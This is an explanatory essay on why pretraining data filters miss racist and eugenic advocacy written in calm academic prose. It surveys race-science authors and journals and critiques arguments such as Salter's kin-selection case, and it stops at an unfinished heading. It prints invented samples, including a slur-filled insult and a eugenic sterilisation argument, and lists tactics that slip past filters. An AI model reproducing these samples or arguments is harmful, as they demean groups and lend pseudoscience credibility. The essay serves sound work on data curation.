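# Racist and Eugenic Advocacy in Scholarly Prose: How Pretraining Filters Score It

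## What counts as advocacy in scholarly prose, and the filters it meets

A large language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when the developer runs it over trillions of tokens and adjusts it after each batch to improve its predictions. Most of that text comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens is 76% web pages and 14% academic PDFs. That is too much for people to read, so developers use automatic filters to choose the pages.

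Advocacy in scholarly prose is text that recommends or justifies harm to a group in the tone and format of academic writing. Some examples argue that one race is by nature inferior to another, or that the state should stop certain people from having children. The second idea belongs to eugenics, the programme of "improving" a population by controlling who reproduces. Such arguments were common in European and American academic writing from the mid-nineteenth century into the twentieth. Modern genetics has discredited the belief in biologically ranked races, but people still write in its favour, often in calm prose with references and no rude words.

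Scholarly prose is a register, a style of language tied to a setting. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into nine main registers, including how-to instructions, discussion forums, narrative, opinion and informational description, and a page can belong to several at once. A calm racist essay would probably be labelled opinion, informational description or both, but these labels would not show what the essay advocates.

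Whether a text counts as advocacy depends on its stance. A text can show a harm (depiction), analyse it (discussion), or present it as right or desirable (endorsement). A novel's scene in a sterilisation clinic is depiction, a court judgment on compensation for the clinic's patients is discussion, and a pamphlet calling for more clinics is endorsement. Philosophers of language draw a related line between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that software that cannot tell the two apart censors counterspeech, the replies that repeat hateful words in order to answer them.

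A text counts as advocacy if it presents harm to a group as justified or desirable, whatever its tone. Often a reader can identify the sentence where the argument moves from a claim of fact to a claim about how people should be treated. A text that only asserts an inherited difference between two groups may well be wrong, but that assertion alone doesn't endorse anything. Many real cases are less clear, because an author can leave readers to infer how the group should be treated.

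In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction for whole web pages. They sort pages into three classes, Safe, Topical and Toxic, with academic studies of societal biases under Topical and "pseudoscientific indoctrination" under Toxic. In the web corpora they examined, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were Toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were Topical. Writing about harm seems to be more common than harmful writing, so a filter that confuses the two can discard a good deal of legitimate text.

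### Three passages about an invented people

The Orveth, the authors, and the references below are fictional. The first passage is an insult of the kind found in comment threads.

> Orveth are thieving, stupid pieces of shit and they breed like rats. Somebody needs to put a stop to it.

The second comes from an essay of 1938 by a physician named Durnford.

> School records from the Orveth districts show a deficit in attainment that thirty years of remedial instruction have not narrowed (Hale, 1929; Pell, 1934). The persistence of the deficit suggests that it passes from parent to child. One need not bear the Orveth ill will to see what follows. A prudent state will discourage, and where necessary prevent, further births in Orveth households.

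The third is a historian's account of that essay.

> In a 1938 essay, Durnford argued that poor attainment among Orveth pupils was hereditary and that the state should prevent further births in Orveth households. The essay did not mention that the schools taught in a language few Orveth children spoke. By 1944 the provincial health board had sterilised about four hundred Orveth women, and its minutes cite Durnford.

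By the test above, the insult and the essay endorse the same harm, and the history does not endorse it. Only the essay is advocacy in scholarly prose, because the insult is in a different register. The essay and the history share a register, most of their vocabulary and even the phrase about further births. Durnford's first two sentences make factual claims, though the second is a poor inference, since bad schooling would persist as well. The normative step comes in the last sentence. An ideal filter would drop the insult and the essay and keep the history.

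The essay matters to developers because a model learns claims, attitudes and styles of reasoning from its corpus, and the essay supplies all three: a claim about heredity, a view of other people's children as a burden to manage, and a way of reasoning from a gap in school results to a policy without considering other explanations. The insult supplies little beyond the attitude. The essay also has the features by which readers recognise reliable writing, such as dated references, an even tone and a disavowal of malice. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, treat it as known that language models reflect the biases of their pretraining data. Register also made a substantial difference to benchmark results when Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one register each, and opinion writing produced the fourth-best model. But those benchmarks measure knowledge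 and reasoning, so they don't show how far a model adopts an author's attitude to a group.

### The pipeline in order

Developers of the best-known models have published little about their filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found no mention of a strategy for removing harmful content in some, including those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The sequence below combines pipelines that developers have described publicly. Real pipelines skip stages and change the order. The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007.

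1. An address list takes in a page's web address and puts out a verdict, keep or drop, before any software reads the text. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combines a list of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, and aims at fraud, pornography, violence and gambling.
2. A word list, or lexical filter, takes in the text and drops the document if it contains any listed word. The makers of C4, a corpus built from a 2019 snapshot, used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) records.
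3. Heuristics take in things a program can count, such as length, the share of symbols and the number of repeated lines, and drop pages outside set limits. Software for identifying languages and removing duplicates usually runs at about this point.
4. A toxicity classifier takes in a sentence or short passage and puts out a score for rude, abusive or hateful language. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, trained two such models on a collection of toxic comments and deleted every web sentence that scored above a threshold.
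5. A quality classifier takes in a document and puts out a score for educational value or for likeness to text that the developer has chosen as good. For the FineWeb-Edu corpus Penedo and colleagues had a large teacher model grade sample pages from 0 to 5, trained a cheaper classifier on the grades, and kept pages that scored 3 or more, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.
6. A harm scorer, the optional last stage, takes in a document and puts out a category or grade for harmful content. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes one that combines language models with a smaller classifier. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adapts its rubric for a language-model judge, a large model working from a written prompt, which returns a number from 0 (safe) to 5 and a short reason such as "hate speech".

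The address list and the heuristics mostly remove junk. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents; address rules removed about 1% of them, length rules 40%, symbol rules 22% and repetition rules 13%. Most pipelines rely on general rules of this sort to remove pages with little information, according to *FLUX* (2026). None of these rules depends on what a page argues. C4's rule against documents of fewer than five sentences would remove all three Orveth passages if they were printed alone. As excerpts from longer pages, the essay and the history should both get through, since they use whole sentences and are not repetitive.

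The address list could stop the essay if it includes the host site. *From Data to Device* (2026) uses one such list for a German-first model. It covers adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news, among other categories. A site that looks like a scholarly journal doesn't fit easily into any of these, though a compiler may have added particular sites by hand.

So whether the essay is kept depends on the later stages, where pipelines differ most. The web steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe include neither a toxicity classifier nor a harm scorer. After deduplication, software sorts pages into 24 topics and ranks them by quality within each, and the developers discard the bottom 40%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that has both a classifier for sensitive content and a model that then rates every document on several measures, including safety. But Stranisci,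 Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* and found that the filters' decisions closely tracked the presence of listed words and that the filters often missed explicit hate speech.

Scholarly prose can also enter a corpus without passing through the web pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues gathered 238 million PDFs with a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories, and cut them to 108 million with checks for language, spam, duplicates, personal information and pages full of tables or numbers. None of those checks assesses what a document argues. Soldaini and colleagues included some 56,000 books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of works in the public domain. Public-domain books are mostly old, and many appeared when eugenics was respectable, so a collection like this plausibly contains real counterparts of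 Durnford.

### Precision, recall and pass rate

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful documents that the filter flags. If *TP* is the number of harmful documents flagged, *FP* the number of harmless ones flagged and *FN* the number of harmful ones missed, then

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)  and  recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

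Mendu and colleagues tested a prompted GPT-4o on pages that two experts had labelled by hand. For Toxic pages in their category of ideological harm, precision was 0.80 and recall 0.57, meaning that 20% of the pages it flagged were flagged wrongly and it missed 43% of the pages it should have flagged. These figures are about the closest they report to a case like the Durnford essay, but they are not a close match, because the category also includes health disinformation and political radicalisation. The test set also had only fifty Toxic pages in this category.

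Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose that a million documents contain a hundred pieces of scholarly advocacy, and that a scorer catches ninety of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It then wrongly flags about ten thousand other documents, so its precision is below 1% despite a recall of 90%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar problem in an audit of 975 documents that a harm scorer had rated as severe. A second annotation confirmed 2.7% of them and found 61% benign. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets and source code.

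Pass rate is the share of a class of documents that a filter keeps. When the filter's job is to remove harmful text, the pass rate of harmful documents is simply one minus recall. The measure is more useful for quality classifiers, which nobody designed to find harm, because it allows a comparison between one class and the corpus as a whole. If a class makes up a share *s* of the corpus before filtering, its share afterwards is

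*s* × (pass rate of the class / pass rate of all documents).

Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a classifier to prefer text resembling pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The ratio of these rates is 1.26, so filtering raised the flagged sentences' share of the corpus by about a quarter. Cruder filters can already detect these sentences, and the ratio for calm advocacy could be higher or lower.

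A pass rate also counts each document once, but a training run may use some documents more than once. In one example of their method, Ettinger and colleagues include the top 5% of pages by quality score seven times each. An essay in that top 5% would appear seven times in the training data but count only once in the pass rate.

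## Who writes it and how the argument is built

Durnford is invented, but he has many real counterparts. The earliest were men whose contemporaries took them seriously as scholars. Francis Galton, the English statistician who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, had already ranked races in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He put Africans about two grades below the English on his scale of natural ability, based on the numbers of eminent men and the impressions of travellers. Madison Grant, a New York lawyer and conservationist, argued in *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916) that northern Europeans were a superior stock in danger of disappearing. He proposed sterilising criminals and the sick first, and eventually what he called "worthless race types". Lothrop Stoddard, who had a doctorate in history from Harvard, warned in *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy* (1920) that growing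 non-white populations threatened white rule, and called for strict limits on their migration.

Views like these had institutional backing. According to Undark's *Draper's Millions*, the Second International Eugenics Congress met at the American Museum of Natural History in 1921, with the inventor Alexander Graham Bell as honorary president and one of its four sections on racial differences. The books look like the ordinary scholarly publishing of their day because they were part of it.

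All three are now in the public domain in the United States, which makes them attractive to developers who want long, well-edited text without legal risk. They can enter pretraining data through the Project Gutenberg books in the Dolma corpus or through larger collections of scanned library books. Such a collection may include Grant's text without the modern introduction or course syllabus that would guide a human reader.

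### Journals with a patron

After the Second World War, such authors could rely less on established journals, and some founded their own. Undark, drawing on the work of the psychologist William Tucker, traces much of the money to Wickliffe Draper, an American heir to a textile-machinery fortune who wanted to preserve racial segregation. The Pioneer Fund, incorporated in 1937, distributed Draper's money to researchers. Draper also paid for *Mankind Quarterly*, an anthropology journal launched at the start of the 1960s. Its first cover showed three heads labelled as if they belonged to three species.

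The early issues had respectable names in them. Henry Garrett, a former chair of psychology at Columbia and past president of the American Psychological Association, wrote that Egypt had more disease because its people were racial "hybrids". One back cover carried an appeal for donations to the University of Edinburgh. The English anthropologist G. Ainsworth Harrison reviewed the journal in 1961 and found many errors, but he thought "the use of words with overtones of moral judgment" was most insidious. Other anthropologists complained that the editors had, without asking the authors, cut paragraphs that disagreed with the board's views on race.

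*Mankind Quarterly* survived all of this because its income didn't depend on other scholars' opinion of it. Its contributors also reached much larger audiences. The journalist Charles Lane counted seventeen of them in the bibliography of *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 bestseller on intelligence and class. Several Pioneer grantees published dozens of papers in *Intelligence*, a mainstream Elsevier journal. *Mankind Quarterly*'s editor, Gerhard Meisenberg, and its assistant editor, Richard Lynn, sat on the editorial board of *Intelligence* until 2018, according to Undark.

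The format is awkward for corpus builders. An article in *Mankind Quarterly* has an abstract, keywords, a volume number, footnotes and a list of references, so checks like those on Olmo 3's academic PDFs would treat it like an article in any other journal.

### The current network

*Race Science Inc*, an undercover investigation by the British anti-racism group HOPE not hate, describes what became of the Pioneer Fund. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish activist, incorporated the Human Diversity Foundation in Wyoming in 2022. Matthew Frost, one of its organisers, told the undercover reporter that the foundation had taken over Pioneer's remaining money, and its leaders said they now had *Mankind Quarterly*. Andrew Conru, an American technology entrepreneur, had given the foundation $1.3 million. After the investigators contacted him, he said he would cut ties.

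The foundation had a research team of about ten people and a separate operation for the public. The researchers first tried to publish in reputable journals, and sometimes succeeded. In 2024, a Cambridge University Press journal on twin research and genetics published an article on IQ by Piffer and Kirkegaard. Papers that such journals rejected could go to *Mankind Quarterly* or to OpenPsych, a set of online journals that Kirkegaard and Davide Piffer founded in 2014. Popular outlets, including the online magazine *Aporia* and a YouTube channel with 110,000 subscribers, then promoted the results.

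The recordings also capture authors discussing their own style. Kirkegaard told the team that a proper academic journal was unlikely to accept an article on "international dysgenics", the supposed genetic decline of populations, unless a colleague could "make the words soft and sweet". Frost planned to present the white nationalist Jared Taylor in a debate format so that the magazine would look less one-sided. HOPE not hate also found that *Aporia* usually put its most extreme views behind a paywall or at the end of an article. Frost said he had deliberately left a claim about the average IQ of Palestinians until the last part of a long thread on X. If the practice is common, it affects filters, because a crawler can't read past a paywall and a scorer that reads only the first page of a document would miss a normative step on the last page.

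*Aporia* is one of a group of magazines and blogs whose writers call their position "race realism" or "human biodiversity", meaning the belief that races differ by nature in intelligence and behaviour. Taylor's *American Renaissance* is an older example. Many of these writers publish on general platforms such as Substack, where *Aporia*'s predecessor was for a time the top-ranked social science newsletter. Blocking the whole platform would also remove a great deal of harmless writing, so an address list has to name each newsletter separately.

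### What reached C4

The best public evidence on these sites is a few years old. The Washington Post (2023) worked with the Allen Institute for AI to rank about ten million websites by the number of tokens each contributed to C4, the 2019 corpus filtered with a word list. The far-right news site Breitbart came 159th. VDARE, an anti-immigration magazine that the Post describes as associated with white supremacy, came 993rd, which puts it in the top 0.01 per cent. The white supremacist forum Stormfront came 27,505th.

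The difference in rank may be partly because the word list stopped the forum and let the magazine through, but the ranks can't establish this, since a site's rank also depends on how much text it published and how many of its pages the crawler visited. The Post ranked only the text left after filtering. It also ranked whole sites, and VDARE's pages would have varied a good deal, so its position doesn't measure how much advocacy the corpus contained. The ranking does establish that a widely used corpus contained a lot of text from at least one magazine of this kind. C4 is too early to provide evidence about *Aporia*, and developers have published no comparable ranking for the corpora behind today's leading models.

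Documents can also arrive through hosts with no political character. The third-largest source in C4 was Scribd, a subscription library of books and documents.

### Essays about civilisation

Some advocates hardly mention biology. They argue that a people is not ready to govern itself, or that its presence endangers a civilisation. The first argument appears in prominent texts. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) placed former German and Ottoman territories under foreign administration because their inhabitants were "not yet able to stand by themselves". Both texts use polite language and present rule over other people as a service to them.

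The second kind is closer to Stoddard. Earnest Sevier Cox, who later received money from Draper, argued in *White America* (1923) that racial mixing would destroy Western civilisation and that Black Americans should therefore have to leave the country. A century later Bo Winegard, *Aporia*'s executive editor, wrote that without white identity European culture would decay and dissolve into "a vast, insipid cultural porridge". Winegard's sentence contains no claim about genes or test scores, and its vocabulary could come from a newspaper column on the decline of the arts.

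These essays are harder to classify than Durnford's. Mill's sentence meets the test for endorsement because it presents the subordination of whole peoples as right, but it takes up only a few lines of a book that argues for individual freedom and that few developers would want to filter out. A scorer that gives each document a single grade therefore cannot grade *On Liberty* well.

### Salter's argument from kin selection

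Much of this writing starts from a premise that scientists accept, extends it further than the evidence allows, moves from fact to recommendation, and arrives at a policy. Durnford starts from school records, extends them to a claim about heredity, and uses his last sentence to recommend a policy.

Frank Salter, an Australian political scientist who worked at the Max Planck Society in Germany, makes a much better argument than Durnford, and it is worth examining closely because so much of it is sound. Salter took up an idea of the sociobiologist Pierre van den Berghe, who saw an ethnic group as like a family and racism as an extended form of love for kin. Van den Berghe called this "ethnic nepotism", according to spiked's *Why both sides are wrong in the race debate* (2008), which describes Salter's extension of the idea as controversial.

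The accepted premise is kin selection. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. In its simplest form the rule is

*c* < *r* × *b*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is the extra genetic likeness of two people over and above that of random members of their population. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. A gene that led its carrier to die for more than two siblings could therefore spread.

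Salter (2008), in *Misunderstandings of Kin Selection and the Delay in Quantifying Ethnic Kinship*, an article in *Mankind Quarterly*, applies the rule to strangers. Hamilton at first required the helper and the relative to share a known recent ancestor, but in the 1970s he relaxed this: what matters is that the recipient is more likely than average to carry the helper's genes, however that came about. Salter uses the change to replace family trees with genetic surveys. In Iceland, family trees going back ten generations give an average kinship between citizens of only 0.00013. Genetic surveys give what Salter calls a typical ethnic kinship of 0.125, about a thousand times as much and equal to that between grandparent and grandchild. (Salter's "kinship" is half of *r* in ordinary families.)

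The survey figure comes from a standard quantity, *F*<sub>ST</sub>, which is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. Jones (2017), in *Kin selection and ethnic group selection*, gives the conversion to relatedness:

*r* = 2*F*<sub>ST</sub> / (1 + *F*<sub>ST</sub>)

For continental races, *F*<sub>ST</sub> is between 0.10 and 0.15, so *r* is between 0.18 and 0.26. Relative to the whole human species, two strangers of the same race are about as related as half-siblings are relative to their own population. This result surprises many people, but Jones accepts the calculation.

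Salter then puts such numbers into Hamilton's rule. He calculates that an Englishman's sacrifice would be "adaptive" if it saved about 120 other English people from replacement by Danish settlers, and that an African would need to save only 2.2 other Africans from replacement by Europeans. The English figure is at least plausible as arithmetic, since Jones lists a median *r* of 0.0064 for neighbouring nations, which gives a break-even point of 1/0.0064, or about 156 people.

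The word "ethny" is already somewhat misleading, because Salter uses it for tribes, nations such as the English and the Japanese, and entire continental races. The 0.125 figure is close to the value for continental races. The median *F*<sub>ST</sub> for neighbouring nations is 0.0032, around forty times smaller, so a reader who remembers that members of an ethny are as close as grandparent and grandchild will be wrong about the English.

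Jones argues that the argument fails because it uses general genetic likeness as *r* in Hamilton's rule. The rule works when *r* is a good estimate of the chance that the recipient carries the same gene for altruism, as it is in a family, where little time has passed since the common ancestor. In a group that has lasted for many generations, altruists have made sacrifices in each one and left fewer descendants than their neighbours. The gene for altruism can then be much rarer among fellow members than their general genetic likeness would suggest. If selection on the gene was too weak to have this effect, the sacrifices the theory predicts are also tiny, nothing like dying for 120 strangers. Jones calls this objection fatal to the version of the argument that Salter published with the geneticist Henry Harpending in 2013. Jones also points out that the prediction is odd, because strangers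 of the same race in a mixed city don't treat one another with the spontaneous generosity of half-siblings.

Jones thinks favouritism towards one's ethnic group could still have evolved in another way, if groups that enforced solidarity as a custom outcompeted groups that did not. He offers a simple model of this process but leaves open whether it happened in human history.

A more familiar objection is weaker. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, reject Salter's extension, arguing that genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to the variation between them. The variation within groups is much larger, at 85 to 90% of the total even for continental races, but the remaining 10 to 15% produces *r* values of 0.18 to 0.26. Salter's article also includes a reply to this objection, an appendix in which Harpending shows that most variation lies within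 nuclear families too. A critic who relies on the objection will therefore meet a prepared answer, and so might a language model that has learned to make the same objection.

Salter's normative step is easy to miss because he expresses it in biological terms. When a group's relative numbers fall in its own territory, he writes, every member "loses inclusive fitness", and loses more than by failing to have children. The word "loses" suggests a misfortune, but "adaptive", by the definition Salter takes from Hamilton, means only that a behaviour preserves or increases the frequency of the actor's genes, and nothing in biology gives anyone a reason to want that. Contraception lowers fitness, and few people who use it think they have failed in a duty to their genes. This objection would hold even if Jones were mistaken about the mathematics.

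Once a reader accepts that every member of a nation suffers when its share of the population falls, it follows that immigrants do harm by arriving and that keeping them out is a form of self-defence. Salter had set out this case at length in *On Genetic Interests: Family, Ethnicity, and Humanity in an Age of Mass Migration* (2003). The publisher's description refers to strategies and ethics for conserving "our genetic interests". MacDonald (2004), a psychologist notorious for antisemitic theories, recommended the book to policy-makers in an admiring review, *Genetic Interests of Ethnic Groups*, and quoted the biologist E. O. Wilson's praise from its jacket.

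Scarso and colleagues condensed the whole argument into three sentences so that language models could rate its credibility. Their version implies its recommendations through verbs and never uses the word "should". It refers to "protecting the collective gene pool", to migration that "erodes" genetic continuity, and to institutions that "preserve the integrity of distinct populations". Harrison had objected to this habit in 1961. A scorer that looks for an explicit "ought" would miss the normative step.

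### How Lynn's numbers travel

Salter shows the steps of his argument, so readers can check them, but in Richard Lynn's work the weak step is hidden in a table of national IQ figures. Lynn, who died in 2023, was a psychologist at the University of Ulster and president of the Pioneer Fund. In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), he and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen gave an average IQ for each of 185 countries, and Lynn kept revising the list in later books.

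For 81 countries, Lynn and Vanhanen found one or more studies in which a group of people had taken an intelligence test. They put the scores on a scale where the British average was 100, corrected for the date of the test, and took an average. The other 104 countries had no test results, so Lynn and Vanhanen estimated their figures from countries they considered comparable. El Salvador, for example, had no test results and received an IQ of 84, the rounded average of 79 for Guatemala and 88 for Colombia.

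The data for the tested countries also have problems. The figure of 59 for Equatorial Guinea, the lowest on the list, came from children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. Other samples were small, or came from one town or one school. The average for sub-Saharan Africa depended heavily on which studies were included. In 2010 the Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues searched the literature systematically and found an average of about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Wicherts and colleagues also doubted that the tests measured the same thing in African and Western samples, so 82 is not a sound measure of ability either.

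Ordinary statistics would not reveal most of this. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 by construction, so a random sample of fifty people gives a standard error of 15/√50, about 2 points. Someone who saw only the sample size might conclude that the figure was accurate to within about 4 points. But that calculation assumes a random sample of the country, and fifty children from a single institution are not a random sample, so the possible error is unknown and could be very large.

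The published table reduces all of this to one whole number per country. Other researchers can copy the column into a spreadsheet and correlate it with income, crime or disease, and their readers see "national IQ" as a variable with a citation. In 2020 *Psychological Science* published and then retracted a paper of this kind, co-written by Winegard, on religious belief and violent crime across countries. HOPE not hate reports that the journal's editor concluded that the IQ data were unreliable and called the failure to acknowledge criticism of Lynn "unfortunate". The figures remain available despite the retraction, and AI search tools have since repeated them.

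Lynn's table alone would not count as advocacy by the test of endorsement, because it makes no recommendation, but advocates can use it as a premise. The man who murdered ten Black people in a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 cited a paper by Piffer on intelligence and race, and in his manifesto he went from a claim about IQ to demanding that Black people be removed from Western civilisation. In a training corpus, the table, the paper that cites it and the essay that draws the conclusion are separate documents, so a filter that scores each on its own will find the endorsement only in the essay.

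### The surface

The same devices turn up in this writing again and again. The examples below are paraphrases of typical moves, transferred to the Orveth.

| Device | Paraphrased example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | The evidence is not final, but it would be rash to plan schools as if heredity played no part. | The claim is modest and the policy goes ahead anyway. |
| Passive voice | Limits on Orveth births have long been thought necessary. | Nobody in particular holds the view or carries it out. |
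| Disclaimer of hatred | I have known many admirable Orveth and wish them well. | An objection looks like an accusation about the author's character. |
| Circular citation | The deficit is well established (Pell, 1934). Pell's source is Hale, and Hale's is a lecture by Pell. | One weak observation looks like several. |
| Appeal to suppressed truth | Most specialists accept this privately and dare not publish it. | The lack of support becomes evidence of fear. |
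| Concern for the group harmed | It is cruel to keep Orveth children in schools where they can only fail. | The harm looks like a kindness. |

Salter's article contains real examples of several of these devices. He writes that the finding "spectacularly confirms" earlier theories, then concedes that knowing ethnic kinship "does not constitute a proof". The article is built around an appeal to suppressed truth. Salter sets out to explain why nobody calculated ethnic kinship for thirty years, and one of his answers is the political culture of universities. He is courteous throughout, and introduces the geneticists he disagrees with as distinguished scientists. The publisher's description of the book includes the disclaimer that ethnocentrism can be "hazardous when taken to extremes", which implies that it is not hazardous in moderation.

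Circular citation is easier to see across a whole network than in one article. Of OpenPsych's fifteen most frequent contributors in 2018, eleven had also written for *Mankind Quarterly* in the previous three years, and most of OpenPsych's reviewers were also its authors. An OpenPsych paper can therefore have a full list of references and a record of peer review without anyone outside the group having checked it.

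But honest researchers use nearly all of these devices. They hedge because they are uncertain, cite colleagues because their field is small, and sometimes complain with good reason that journals ignored them. Hereditarian researchers, who think genes explain part of the gap in average scores between groups, object that critics use these devices as grounds to dismiss their work unread. The devices can help a reader find passages to check, but the claims in those passages are what matter.

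Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) name two of these patterns in *TOXIFRENCH*, a dataset of 53,622 comments from French online forums. "Pseudo-rational manipulation" is the use of apparent scientific or logical rigour to normalise a toxic position. Durnford's references fit this definition, and so does Lynn's table when an author uses it that way. "Deceptive benevolence" is a hateful proposal in a polite, rational or seemingly kind form, like the concern for Orveth children in the table. They also distinguish quoting toxic speech with endorsement from quoting it without, and have a category for mentions that leave the author's stance unclear. A language model used these definitions to write an analysis of each comment. The categories are useful vocabulary for essays, but the comments are only 5 to 25 words long, so the dataset doesn't show how well a model would apply the categories to an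 essay.

Researchers on political communication, among them Patrícia Rossini, distinguish incivility from intolerance. Incivility is a matter of tone and includes insults, swearing and contempt for an opponent, while intolerance is content that denies some people equal rights or equal standing. The two often occur together, as in the comment that the Orveth "breed like rats", but either can occur without the other. Durnford expresses intolerance in a perfectly civil tone, whereas someone who swears at the provincial health board for sterilising Orveth women is being uncivil in defence of their rights.

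Delaval and colleagues recognise the difference in principle, and told the models they tested that a message can be toxic without an insult and harmless with one. The difference was harder to apply, and one of their annotators wondered whether an offensive position on immigration was objectively toxic or "simply a viewpoint I reject". When they compared their model's results with the labels in another dataset, they argued that the model was right not to flag the phrase "Article on why girls are bad at math". They wrote that the phrase spreads a misogynistic stereotype but falls below their threshold because it attacks no one directly and incites nothing.

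## Why word lists and toxicity classifiers miss it

Older filters for harmful text respond mainly to incivility. A word list matches offensive words, and a toxicity classifier imitates the judgments of people who rated rude comments. Durnford's essay is intolerant but civil, so neither filter has much to detect.

### The word list behind C4

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company that wanted to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), staff chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" C4's developers used the list for a different purpose, dropping every document that contained even one of the words.

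The list mostly matches sexual terms. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran it over sentences from Common Crawl, the five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". They also tried a list of slurs from Hatebase, an online database of hateful terms, and its top five were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A historian of slavery can hardly avoid "slave", and it isn't clear why "married to" is there. "Blacks" might catch some racist essays, but it would also catch historians who quote them.

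C4's rule gets two of the three passages right. It drops the Orveth insult, because "shit" is on the list, and keeps the history, but it also keeps the essay. Full-length documents have more chances to include a listed word. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed. A thirty-page essay on Orveth births or a thirty-page history of the sterilisations could easily use the word "sex" somewhere, and the rule would then drop it, whatever it argued.

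Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* that people can express hateful content without using any of the words on C4's blocklist.

An address list doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it works only for sites that somebody has listed. The best-known source is UT1, a collection of lists that the University of Toulouse Capitole maintains for schools and other institutions that block websites. RefinedWeb took its 4.6 million blocked domains from UT1. Nearly all of these are adult sites, and the category for hate and racism contains only a few hundred. Whether an address list blocked the Orveth passages would depend entirely on where they appeared. It would very probably let all three through if the insult were in a newspaper's comment section, the essay in a digital library and the history on a university's website.

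### How a classifier learns rudeness

Developers train a toxicity classifier by asking people to label a large number of comments, then adjusting a model until its scores match the labels. What the model learns depends on the comments and on the question the raters answered. The best-known classifier is Perspective, from Google's offshoot Jigsaw. Its researchers counted a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a conversation (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The insult clearly fits this definition. Durnford's essay might well make an Orveth reader leave, but a rater from outside the group could easily take it for a dull paragraph about schools.

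The classifiers for the Dolma corpus were trained on an earlier Jigsaw collection of comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Raters could label a comment as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, a threat, an insult or identity hate. Only the last label concerns groups, and raters gave it to about 1% of the comments. Dolma's developers trained one classifier to detect obscenity and another to detect "hate", but they counted a comment as hateful if it had any label besides obscene. The examples of hate could therefore include a comment calling another editor an idiot, and the examples of harmless text might well include a polite defense of a theory of racial inferiority.

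Dolma's classifiers are also limited by their design. They use FastText, a simple, fast method that turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists and calculates a score from the average. This can recognise abusive vocabulary, but it can't represent how one sentence supports the next. Perspective's more capable model takes word order into account, but it still learns from ratings of rudeness.

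Hate speech datasets have a similar bias, because researchers often found their examples by searching for offensive words. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) reports that 70% and 74% of the hateful posts in two widely used Twitter datasets contain swearing, compared with 8% in a dataset from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

In *Very Fine People*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Hemphill compared about 275,000 Stormfront posts and 756,000 tweets from accounts linked to the "alt-right" with 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments, all from 2015 to 2021. The white supremacists swore less than the Reddit users, and some of them had talked openly about wanting to look respectable. A filter that treats swearing as a sign of hate would therefore rate the Reddit comments as more hateful.

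Hemphill also trained a simple model on the words in the posts, and it distinguished Stormfront from Reddit with 91% accuracy. The most telling word was "anti-white". So vocabulary can be quite informative if the training examples come from the right sources. But the Reddit comments were often about games and entertainment, so a model can score well on this task by recognising the subject of a post. Durnford's essay and the historian's account are much harder to separate because they have the same subject.

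Nobody has published scores for passages like these three, but the training data suggest how a classifier would score them. It would very probably flag the insult, which has the swearing, name-calling and comparison with animals that raters mark as toxic. The essay and the history have none of these, so a classifier that passes one will probably pass the other.

Dolma's developers deleted flagged sentences and kept the rest of the page, which could make some advocacy look better. If Durnford had once called the Orveth vermin, the filter might have removed that sentence, the best clue to his attitude, and kept his argument.

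### The history of implicit hate

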